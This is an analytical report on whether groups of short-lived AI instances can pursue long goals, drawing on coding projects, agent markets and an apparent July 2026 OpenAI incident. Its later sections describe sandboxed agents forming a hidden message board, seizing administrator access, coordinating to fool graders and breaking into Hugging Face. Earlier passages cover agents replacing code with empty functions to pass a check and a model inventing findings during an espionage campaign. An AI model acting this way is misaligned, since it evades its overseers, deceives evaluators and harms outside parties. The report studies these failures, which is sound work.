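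Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a checker bids 6, and the checker's final answer earns a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the executor, so it gains 3. The executor pays 5 and receives 6, and the checker pays 6 and receives 10. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 6 while the other two still profit. But a checker that keeps losing goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the executor. So rewards and losses gradually reach the earlier steps. Agents also pay rent, so those that rarely act run out of money. The system replaces bankrupt agents with corrected versions and makes modified copies of rich ones.

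*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, compares groups of agents with single agents. On a set of math problems, a group built on the small model Llama 3.1 averaged 43.9 percent, below the single agent's 51.9 percent, although the group's members could write only short outputs. The group's best run reached 57 percent. On financial questions, the group average was 52.5 percent, compared with 45 percent for the single agent, even though each member could use only one of the four tools.

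According to John, the comparison with a single model at an equal computing budget has yet to be done. However, *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) reports that on a news research task, a market of small-model agents achieved 82 percent of the accuracy gain from a stronger model, at about a tenth of the cost.

The market is unusual among these experiments because it replaces agents while it runs. On the financial questions, turning off the replacement of failed agents cut average accuracy from 52.5 to 26 percent. Replacing agents therefore helped, at least when each new agent started from a corrected version of its predecessor's instructions. No agent had to understand the whole process. But the researchers set the reward, and an agent earned money only from events within a single task. Like the competing companies in Critch's story, such a market can improve steadily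 even if it cannot accept a loss now for a gain next year.

### Whether fresh instances escape old mistakes

Models can make mistakes over a long run even when each step is simple, which might favor short runs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

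To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model made a new one at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Very large models had almost no trouble with a long, error-free record, but errors in the record still made them perform worse.

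Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring to earlier ones. Since the leading models now reason in this way, self-conditioning in its simple form may have mostly disappeared. Sinha and colleagues did find something like it in realistic tasks, where they judged that agents had repeated earlier mistakes in 20 to 48 percent of the failed runs they examined, depending on the benchmark. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

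Self-conditioning can lower the success rate on long tasks only when mistakes can still be found and repaired. If one mistake ruins the task, the effect can't change the outcome, because it begins only after that mistake.

A fresh instance begins without the old conversation, so it should escape the effect. Sinha and colleagues found that models did better when they saw only the last few turns. But their task was ideal for dropping old turns, because the next step required only the current total from them. A fresh instance that inherited a wrong total, as Ought's programmers inherited the faulty line of code, would add the next number correctly and still pass on a wrong total.

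It is not yet known whether a shared record full of errors also makes a newcomer more error-prone. The researchers wrote the errors into the record themselves, so the effect came from the errors appearing as the model's own answers. An instance that receives its predecessor's whole conversation as if it were its own is in the same position. One that reads a short note from "the previous engineer" may trust it less, which would be a reason to use such notes for handoffs.

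### Short and long lives compared

The most direct test of the many-instances reply would compare one long run, ten shorter runs and a hundred very short runs, each with the same total budget. The closest 2026 studies make only parts of this comparison.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. Starting a fresh session from the existing code helped much more when the old session was stuck than when it was still improving. After 8.2 hours on a program called delta, a session using GPT-6.1 Sol was stuck on one feature, the coloring of code. In the next hour, it spent 52 of its 55 comparisons with the original program on that feature and passed no more tests than before (776 of 949). Two fresh sessions that started from the same code examined 37 and 22 features in their first hour, and were passing more tests than the old session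 within half an hour. On two other programs, the old session kept improving, and a fresh one gained an early lead of only about half a percentage point.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that an agent left to run for tens of hours became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Restarting it every hour helped, although the researchers only observed this and didn't test it against a control. Five minutes before each restart, a program prompted the agent to update the files that its successor would read. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) uses the same approach in a system called Engram. When an agent runs out of useful ideas, it leaves a summary and a full archive for a successor that starts with an empty context.

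These results suggest that a short working life for each member can be an advantage for a collective, provided that the record is good. They are weaker evidence about goals that take years, because the game experiment lasted 12 hours, the fight over programming languages lasted four, and many of Kim's trials involved only a few thousand tokens. Given more time, successful teams might lose track of the goal, and failing teams might learn how to organise themselves.

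The researchers also assigned every goal and usually reinforced it through instructions or rewards. A collective with a misaligned goal would have to maintain it without that help, and perhaps while its developers were trying to remove it. Apart from the market and the restarted sessions, the teams mostly finished with the members they started with, so there is little evidence on what happens to a goal after a hundred agents have been replaced. Some software projects have run for days and through many more sessions, but they were not compared with a single agent working on the same project.

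## Large projects and operations carried out by many AI sessions

In early 2026, developers began publishing accounts of software projects that lasted for days or weeks and took hundreds or thousands of AI runs. Most of these developers work for companies that sell AI models or tools, but their accounts are still useful evidence of what happens to a goal when new instances keep taking over the work.

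### A compiler without a manager

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions of Claude Opus 4.6, and it cost just under $20,000. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. If all 16 loops ran without a break, the average session lasted less than three hours.

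The project had no orchestrator. To claim a task, an instance added a small text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two instances claimed the same task, the version-control system that held the code forced the second to choose another. The instance then did the work, merged it with the other instances' work and deleted the file. Otherwise the instances communicated only through the code and the notes they left in it. They kept progress files for new instances, and an instance stuck on a bug often kept a list of approaches that had failed.

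Carlini, a researcher at the company, put most of his own effort into the tests and their feedback. He says the checker has to be nearly perfect, as the earlier arithmetic also suggests, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks to block such changes.

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one to work on. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was harder because compiling it is a single large task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the agents' compiler had mishandled something in that selection, and further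 rounds could narrow down the files responsible. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files.

The finished compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working Linux for three kinds of processor. It passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who has created compilers, reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation" (quoted in Willison, *The Claude C Compiler*).

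The compiler also has serious defects. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Its assembler and linker, the tools that finish the translation, are still buggy. On ordinary PC processors, it has to call GCC for a small piece of code that starts Linux, because its own version is over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but fixes frequently broke something else. He thinks the project has nearly reached the limits of the model.

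That limit matters for the many-instances reply because, if changes become more likely to break other parts as a program grows, adding instances eventually stops helping. A better model raises the limit, though. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real program.

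A compiler is also a very favorable case because, unlike most projects, it comes with ready-made test suites and a finished product to compare against. Even so, when all 16 agents were stuck on the kernel, Carlini had to find a new way to divide the work.

### Why Cursor gave up on equal agents

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, also began with agents of equal status, but the arrangement failed. Lin says in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents coordinated through one shared file, which each had to lock before changing. They held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then let agents write without a lock and rejected any change based on an out-of-date copy of the file. This worked better, but the deeper problem was that the agents made small, safe changes and none took responsibility for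 the hard parts.

Carlini's equal agents probably did better than Cursor's because they claimed each task with a separate file, so they didn't have to queue for one lock, and because the failing tests gave each new agent a list of the remaining work, including the hard parts. Cursor's agents were building a web browser from published web standards and screenshots of how pages should look, which give less guidance on what to do next.

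Cursor's next design divided the roles. A planner set out the work, an executor was responsible for completing it, and workers each did one task. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether to run another cycle, which would start fresh. This solved many of the coordination problems. But Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that each cycle had to wait for the slowest worker, and that nobody could change a bad plan until the next cycle.

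Lin therefore merged the planner and the executor and removed the judge. The combined agent had too many jobs. It paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the project finished when it wasn't. In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the user's whole instruction and writes no code. It can hand parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them again. Each worker is told only about its own task, and it sends the planner that assigned the task a handoff describing what it did, any concerns and any departures from the task. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and combined the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

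So Cursor could do without the judge, but it still needed one agent to own the whole goal. This is close to the earlier arrangement in which one planner holds the goal and the workers don't need to. It tests short-lived instances less purely than the compiler did, because a planner keeps receiving handoffs and making new plans while workers come and go. To keep its agents from drifting, Cursor had them summarise their context when it filled up and rewrite their notes instead of adding to them. Better individual models also helped. Lin found GPT-5.2 much better than Claude Opus 4.5 at staying focused, and Cursor told Fortune (2026) that models can now stay coherent for much longer.

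In an interview in Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin says that at the peak about 2,000 agents were working on the browser at once. The longest run lasted about a week. People could stop a run but couldn't steer it.

Between runs, however, people changed the instructions. The agents had explored obscure features because people had told them to implement the web standards without saying which features mattered most. The first simple version also had a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. In a later run, the agents badly broke the code by splitting the program into many parts, but they brought it back toward working order within a few days. That is good evidence that a collective can recover from a large disruption, but weaker evidence that it can tell when its whole approach is wrong, since people had rewritten the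 instructions before that run.

Cursor also used the system to move its own product from one programming framework to another. The migration took more than three weeks and passed the automatic checks, but Lin said it still needed careful review.

### The dispute over the browser

Cursor announced on 14 January 2026 that its agents had written over a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. Two days later, the blog post *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported 34 errors from an attempt to build the browser. It also reported that none of the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) compiled cleanly. Cursor had neither published build instructions nor identified a version that worked.

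Lin's explanation is that the system tolerated errors on purpose. When Cursor required every commit to be correct, one small mistake stopped everyone, and many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. So Cursor let agents leave small errors for others to fix, and Lin says the number of errors stayed small and steady.

Both accounts could be right. If new errors appear as fast as old ones disappear, the program may never compile, even though each error lasts only a few minutes. At the system's peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits would take only six minutes. But users need at least one version that works, and Lin accepts that such a system needs a final round of repairs before release.

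On 19 January, after Cursor had added build instructions, the programmer Simon Willison got the browser running. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reports that Google's home page and Willison's own blog looked mostly correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign near the search button. JavaScript, which many websites need, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it.

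The browser was also not entirely "from scratch". The agents used existing software for some of the page layout. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine as a stopgap so it wouldn't have to wait for the agents writing a new one. Lin says he hadn't specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. A later run had a list of forbidden libraries.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5 percent of systems the company sees. It estimated that a change would take about four times as long as in a well-built program. The company sells the tool that produced the score. Many AI instances can build on poor code for a week, but over several years the extra time needed for each change could become the main obstacle to a long-term goal.

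The blogger who had criticised the browser then built another with a single AI agent, in three days and 20,000 lines of code. Willison (2026), *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found that it displayed his blog well apart from a missing image. A basic browser therefore needs far fewer than a million lines, and the number of lines is a poor measure of how much a collective has achieved. However, a skilled person directed the single agent throughout, so this was not a fair test of one agent against many.

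### Bun: an old program as the goal

A real project now resembles the example from the beginning, in which a company wants to move its accounting program from one programming language to another. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used instances of Claude to move it from Zig to Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the move took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing. Sumner supervised it alone. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was using his employer's model, much of the time in a version it had not yet released.

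The work used about 50 workflows, which are programs that start instances and pass results between them. Up to 64 instances worked at once. Before they began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from the old language into the new one, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. One workflow produced a table of how long the program needs each piece of data in memory. Sumner tried the method on 3 files before applying it to all 1,448.

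For each file, one instance wrote the new version, two reviewed it, and another made the corrections. The reviewers were told to assume the code was wrong, and they didn't see the writer's reasoning. In one case they caught a mistake that would have made the program free the same memory twice, although the code compiled and looked plausible. The reviewers were copies of the same model as the writer, so different instructions and a fresh context can evidently be enough for one copy to catch another's mistake.

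The finished translation didn't work at first. Sumner had another workflow collect about 16,000 compiler errors and divide them among the instances. Bun's own test suite then checked the translation. The suite makes more than a million checks and is written in a third language, so it could test both the old and new versions. Two days after the first full automatic test, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

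Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he usually changed the process instead of the code. About two minutes into the main translation, instances were undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later he asked for every part of the program to compile, and the instances replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which met the literal instruction but defeated its purpose. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

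The new version had 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), and Sumner says the team has fixed them all. One came from a failed handoff. An instance had used 64 as a placeholder where the original had 2,048, and left a note that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. As a result, the limit on how many long file names Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into it. The note was in the shared record, but nothing made a later instance act on it, and the tests didn't cover the case.

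The evidence that the port works is better than the evidence for Cursor's browser. Anthropic has used the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number later than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports this. The figure of about a year for three engineers to do the same work is Sumner's own estimate.

The port shows that a collective can do a very large amount of connected work. It gives less evidence about whether a collective can choose what to do, because the old program determined almost every detail of how the new one should behave, and an instance could look up the answer whenever it was unsure.

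### A group whose goals keep changing

Most long-term goals have no old program to copy and no test suite. The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage has run since April 2025, gives models goals closer to these, usually much vaguer than building a compiler. The models come from several companies, and each has its own computer and talks with the others in a group chat. Their first goal was to raise as much money as they could for a charity of their choice, and they raised roughly $2,000 in about a month.

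The amount raised measures success but gives agents poor feedback on their work. An agent can use a failing test to find which part of a program to look at, but it can't tell from a low donation total whether to rewrite its emails, find a different audience or pick another charity. The result of any change may also take days to appear.

The Village has outlasted many of its members because the organisers bring in new models and retire old ones. But they also replace its goals, typically after a few weeks, so we can infer little from its age about whether the agents could pursue one goal for a year.

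### An espionage campaign run by people

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Claude instances searched for weaknesses, broke in, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value. People chose the targets, decided when to move from searching to attacking, approved the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and made the final decision on what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator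 for two to ten minutes.

The software around the model kept track of each attack and combined results from different sessions. Claude also recorded its findings and actions, so work could resume after an interruption or pass from one operator to another. Some operations continued over several days this way, and the group seems to have later handed its access to other teams.

The 80 to 90 percent figure covers carrying out the attacks, but not building the software that made them possible. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built this software and that this was the hardest part (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He said the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, but was "not fully automatic". A diagram of the attack shows at least four points where a person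 checked Claude's output or sent it back.

These checks were necessary because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Klein also said that the group worked mostly from nine to six and took weekends off. If the instances could have carried on alone, the operators would have had little reason to stop them at night.

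Outside critics doubted how much the AI had added. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. He also criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders check whether they have been attacked. A security consultant quoted in The Stack made the same complaint. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these traces privately with other companies and researchers.

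Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't said which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell how long the instances could keep an operation going by themselves. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed.

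This was misuse rather than an AI pursuing a misaligned goal, but it shows that people can use many instances in a harmful operation even if no instance shares that operation's purpose.

### Who changed the plan

| Case | Keeps one goal | Builds on earlier work | Replans after failure | Continues when members are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Yes, through the tests and a fixed prompt | Yes, until fixes often broke other parts | Instances changed their approach to bugs, and Carlini changed how they divided the work | Yes, through nearly 2,000 sessions |
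| Cursor's browser | Yes, through a person's instructions and the root planner | Yes, but the code is hard to maintain | Planners revised tasks, and people revised the instructions between runs | Yes for workers, less clear for the root planner |
| Bun | Yes, through the old program and its tests | Yes | Instances fixed faults, and Sumner changed the process | Yes |
| AI Village | For weeks at a time, through the organisers | Hard to judge, because the goals change | Hard to judge without a clear checker | Yes, with new models |
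| GTG-1002 | Yes, through the operators | Yes, through saved findings and access | Software and instances adapted the technical steps, and people made the main decisions | Yes, across sessions and operators |

People mattered most in replanning. Carlini, Lin and Sumner each noticed that a whole approach wasn't working and changed the tests, the instructions or the process. This doesn't prove that the instances couldn't have done so, because a capable person was available and waiting for them to find a solution would have cost money. But it means that replanning, the hardest of the four tests, is largely untried without human help.

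A collective with a misaligned goal couldn't count on this kind of help, but its developers might provide some by accident, because better tests and clearer handoffs make a collective more capable at whatever it is doing. The collective would also need a way to check its work, as a test suite does for software, and a goal such as gaining influence over a company has no equivalent of a compiler error.

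Software has already taken over some narrower replanning from people. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI-assisted system rebuilt and redeployed its hacking tools whenever security products detected them. Across the operations in that report, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

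## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: how separate agents organised

In the projects described so far, people set the goal and changed the approach when it failed. In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI organised themselves, although the company had meant to keep them apart.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent, here meaning one instance working through one run, received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. Each worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computer without internet access, but all the sandboxes got their software packages from the same internal store, which ran on Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days, estimate that about 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model and the rest were GPT-5.6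 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

The agents that discussed their tasks with each other were mostly stuck. Some of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed were among those 198.

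| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents in a software store |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store |
| 4–6 July | Agents' traffic brings the store down, and OpenAI replaces it with an empty one |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 9 July | The founder of the main board hands its work to a successor |
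| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 12 July | A large group of runs ends at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 19 July | Agents from a different model regain administrator access to the store |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

### From scattered notes to a message board

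The board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. They used the ordinary credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so at this stage they didn't have to break into anything.

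In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, wrote, based on a report of a conference talk by OpenAI staff, that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. In OpenAI's later, less flattering account, the agents' traffic overloaded the store on 4 July, and the staff who investigated found that somebody had gained administrator access. They replaced the store, which wiped the messages, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't yet understand that a board existed or why it mattered.

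On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of new agents. By 17:00 the next day, some of them were exchanging messages through the new store. At about 23:00, an agent unaware of these messages started what became the main board. It called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. It had noticed that it could create folders in the store and that other agents were using it too. After concluding that its task was impossible, it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

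OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt store to 16:01, about seven hours before Wijk and colleagues date the main board. Both accounts may describe the same agent, because PHASEONE10841 had learned to create folders about seven hours before it posted its request.

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main board, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Going by the labels agents put at the start of their messages, about half of the messages passed on information or ideas, and just over a quarter were questions or requests. Only about 5 percent explicitly coordinated work, for example by sharing plans or claiming tasks.

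### One handoff and what came of it

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the main board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, and it asked for the older agent's full notes. PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer could take over the research. It put its findings and unfinished projects into a file and posted it in pieces.

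The file saved the successor some work. After reading it, the successor noted that it didn't need to inspect one piece of source code because PHASEONE10841 had already done so. The two agents also overlapped, since PHASEONE10841 still had some budget left after the handoff and used part of it to test what others had since discovered.

But the handoff also passed on a mistake. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, but the research paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that a grader would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the grader was strict about this. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Most of the board's work before the attack on Hugging Face therefore went into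 getting around a check that didn't exist. In Ought's longest relay, too, a long chain of workers built on an early mistake that none of them found.

The successor then became an orchestrator, although OpenAI had not appointed one. It reasoned that it should find a way to delegate instead of owning everything, and it sent other agents hundreds of assignments. Most were about fooling the imagined grader by swapping the target program for an easier one, altering the records of runs, or interfering with the grading itself. The agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from the successor, directly or through other agents.

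It was never the only agent assigning work. It sent about 20 percent of all assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5 percent by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Within a day, the agents had organised themselves into a looser version of Cursor's system of planners and subplanners, perhaps partly because OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate.

### Mailboxes, holds and signatures

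Hundreds of agents were posting in one place, and the list of messages soon became too long to read comfortably. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created the first clear mailbox, a folder for messages to one recipient, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later a second agent created a mailbox, apparently independently, and told the others how to leave messages there. It waited another five hours for a reply. Mailboxes began to spread when a further agent looked at another agent's mailbox and copied it. The copying agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries, and by the end of 13 July agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

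Mailboxes spread much as a habit does in an office. Nobody had the authority to impose them, but an agent that saw a working one could copy it immediately. The example also remained available on the board after the agent that invented it had gone.

The agents also needed rules for things they shared. An agent could call a "hold" to ask the others to leave something alone, or claim to own it. Before a risky step, an agent could announce its plan and wait to see whether there was a "veto".

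In one case, a team kept a file in the store that only one member was supposed to change. The file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. The team had no written rule for an absent owner, so the teammate looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation and followed that precedent. It announced a countdown and put the file back when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and left the new arrangement in place.

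The rules often worked less well. One agent announced a higher-stakes action and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. None did, and the agent went ahead. Another agent found its work overwritten despite a hold.

Another weakness was that anyone could post under any name. At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. About half an hour later, an agent called CDA23 posted a public key, which let others check the signatures on its later messages. A signature is a code that only the holder of the matching private key can produce, so a valid one showed that the message came from the same sender as the key. Within two and a half hours of the first key, 19 agents had posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without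 checking the signature.

Programmers already used locks, code owners and digital signatures every day, and the models had presumably read about all of these conventions. The agents still had to recognise which one they needed and get other agents to adopt it. A later group of similar models could probably do the same without seeing this board.

### Volunteers who risked their own runs

An agent could lose its chance of passing by running some of the experiments. The successor appointed long-running agents as recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part. One volunteer got permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to run a test and then wanted to wait two hours. An agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own chances were already spoiled and that the result could help hundreds of others. The volunteer reluctantly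 decided to go ahead.

The clearest gain from this arrangement was information that no agent could have collected on its own. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not watch the grading. On 9 July, agent 49903 suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board when grading began. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. At first, some triggered their own programs, sent false reports and had to apologise. A few later reports came from the grading process, but they revealed very little, and the agents lost interest.

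The successor read these early reports, decided the project mattered, and gave it to a series of new owners, who looked for more volunteers. All the attempts on 10 July seem to have failed. Early the next day, one volunteer, with technical help from at least half a dozen other agents, sent back the beginning of the command that started the grader. Meanwhile 49903, whose idea it was, had set up its own reporting program but deleted it minutes before submitting, to avoid risking its own task.

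This project comes closer to the many-instances reply than the Hanoi experiment does, because the Hanoi researchers supplied the strategy. These agents started with an untested idea, let it lapse, revived it, and improved it through a series of experimenters, each of which had ended before the next began.

Another group of agents investigated why sandboxes sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, hoping that a crash might load an easier version of their target program. One agent urged another to try causing one. The second agent announced its experiment and never posted again. Within ten minutes, others had told everyone not to repeat it.

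The agents then looked for patterns in the spontaneous crashes. They blamed memory errors until several agents reported crashes without them. One agent predicted the next wave of crashes from very little evidence and was wrong. Eventually, an agent called NEWSIG built an automatic monitor that posted regular signals, so the others could see exactly when the signals stopped. The group corrected its theories, but much of this effort produced only minor details about how the crashes worked.

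### From 20 to over 90 percent

The attack on Hugging Face also began with a request from PHASEONE10841, which found on 9 July that the site held a restricted dataset that might be useful and asked on the board whether anyone had login credentials. The next day, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. Early on 11 July, it found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private information. Another agent reproduced the result and posted the method, and a third created a place on the board for work on Hugging Face.

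At that point about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. That share climbed quickly from about 06:00 and eventually passed 90 percent, with the most new participants joining between 08:00 and 09:00. Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents as active on the board in this period, although some of those that joined the attack may have helped only briefly. About 700 agents took part over the whole attack, roughly 58 percent of the 1,200 that ever used the board. This share is lower presumably because many of the other agents had finished before the attack began.

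Most of the agents that joined did so to learn about the grader. The board made switching easy because an agent could read the announcement, copy a working method and take on a piece of the work almost at once. Copies of the same model are also likely to react the same way to the same news.

New coordinators, including agents called JAN183411 and LILY, assigned the others to separate parts of the attack. JAN183411 had been the first to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server, at about 16:00. According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

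The rush probably didn't help the agents' purpose. Hundreds of them left other projects, and by the morning of 12 July the attack had produced nothing useful for fooling a grader. The successor seems to have been more selective. It assigned agents to find out whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ExploitGym targets, and asked for negative results as well as positive ones. When they found no connection, it appeared to drop the question, though that may be because its run ended soon afterwards. The collective was much better at moving hundreds of agents to a new project than at judging whether the project was worth it.

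### After the coordinators had gone

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven of the attack's leading coordinators had ended. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped together, but they suspect that an outside process killed the runs before they had used up their budgets.

Activity on the board then fell sharply. It would probably have fallen even if the coordinators had survived, because many ordinary members had gone too and the attack had yielded little. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that the group depended on its coordinators.

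The attack continued after those agents ended. OpenAI's timeline shows agents collecting further credentials from Hugging Face throughout 12 July. Shortly before 01:00 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the mass ending, agents copied private source code. They got in with a credential taken on the evening of 11 July, although it's unclear whether the agents that took it were still running. On 13 July the remaining agents also broke into OpenAI's software store again and regained administrator access. CDA23, the agent that introduced signatures, helped to coordinate this work and perhaps the rest of the attack. So the collective had at least one new coordinator within about 30 hours, and it was still improving its conventions on the day Hugging Face locked it out.

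Work also survived interruptions within a single run. When a sandbox returned to an earlier state, the agent lost its memory of recent work, but its messages stayed on the board. Some agents therefore posted backups of their notes. One agent reasoned about messages it had evidently written but didn't remember sending.

The board remained in place after 13 July, when the period that Wijk and colleagues studied ends. A later group of agents rediscovered it and began signing their messages, as earlier agents had. On 19 July, agents from a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the store that anyone could read, and used them to regain administrator access. In a cleanup the next day, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages.

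A collective could apparently recover a good deal from either its weights or its record. On 6 July OpenAI erased the record but kept using the research model, and agents had new boards within three days. On 19 July the model was different but the record remained, and agents regained access that others had first gained six days earlier.

Both cases have confounding factors. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed, and its review of one of the training runs found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more common as training went on. The company thinks this training made the agents in July more likely to think of a message board. But those agents also faced impossible tasks and could see traces of each other's downloads, which might have been enough to give them the idea. The agents of 19 July came from the same company and were taking the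 same kind of test, so they may have been looking for such material.

The agents of 19 July also inherited tools and methods from their predecessors, not a goal. They would have wanted to pass ExploitGym without any message from earlier agents, because OpenAI had given them ExploitGym tasks. The incident therefore supports the claim that tools and methods can outlast the agents that made them, but it hardly tests whether a goal can outlast the agents that held it.

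### How far to trust the reconstruction

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They received the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. They traced 100 random messages and found that agents in their dataset had written 99. Parts of many transcripts were missing, but they believe they had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

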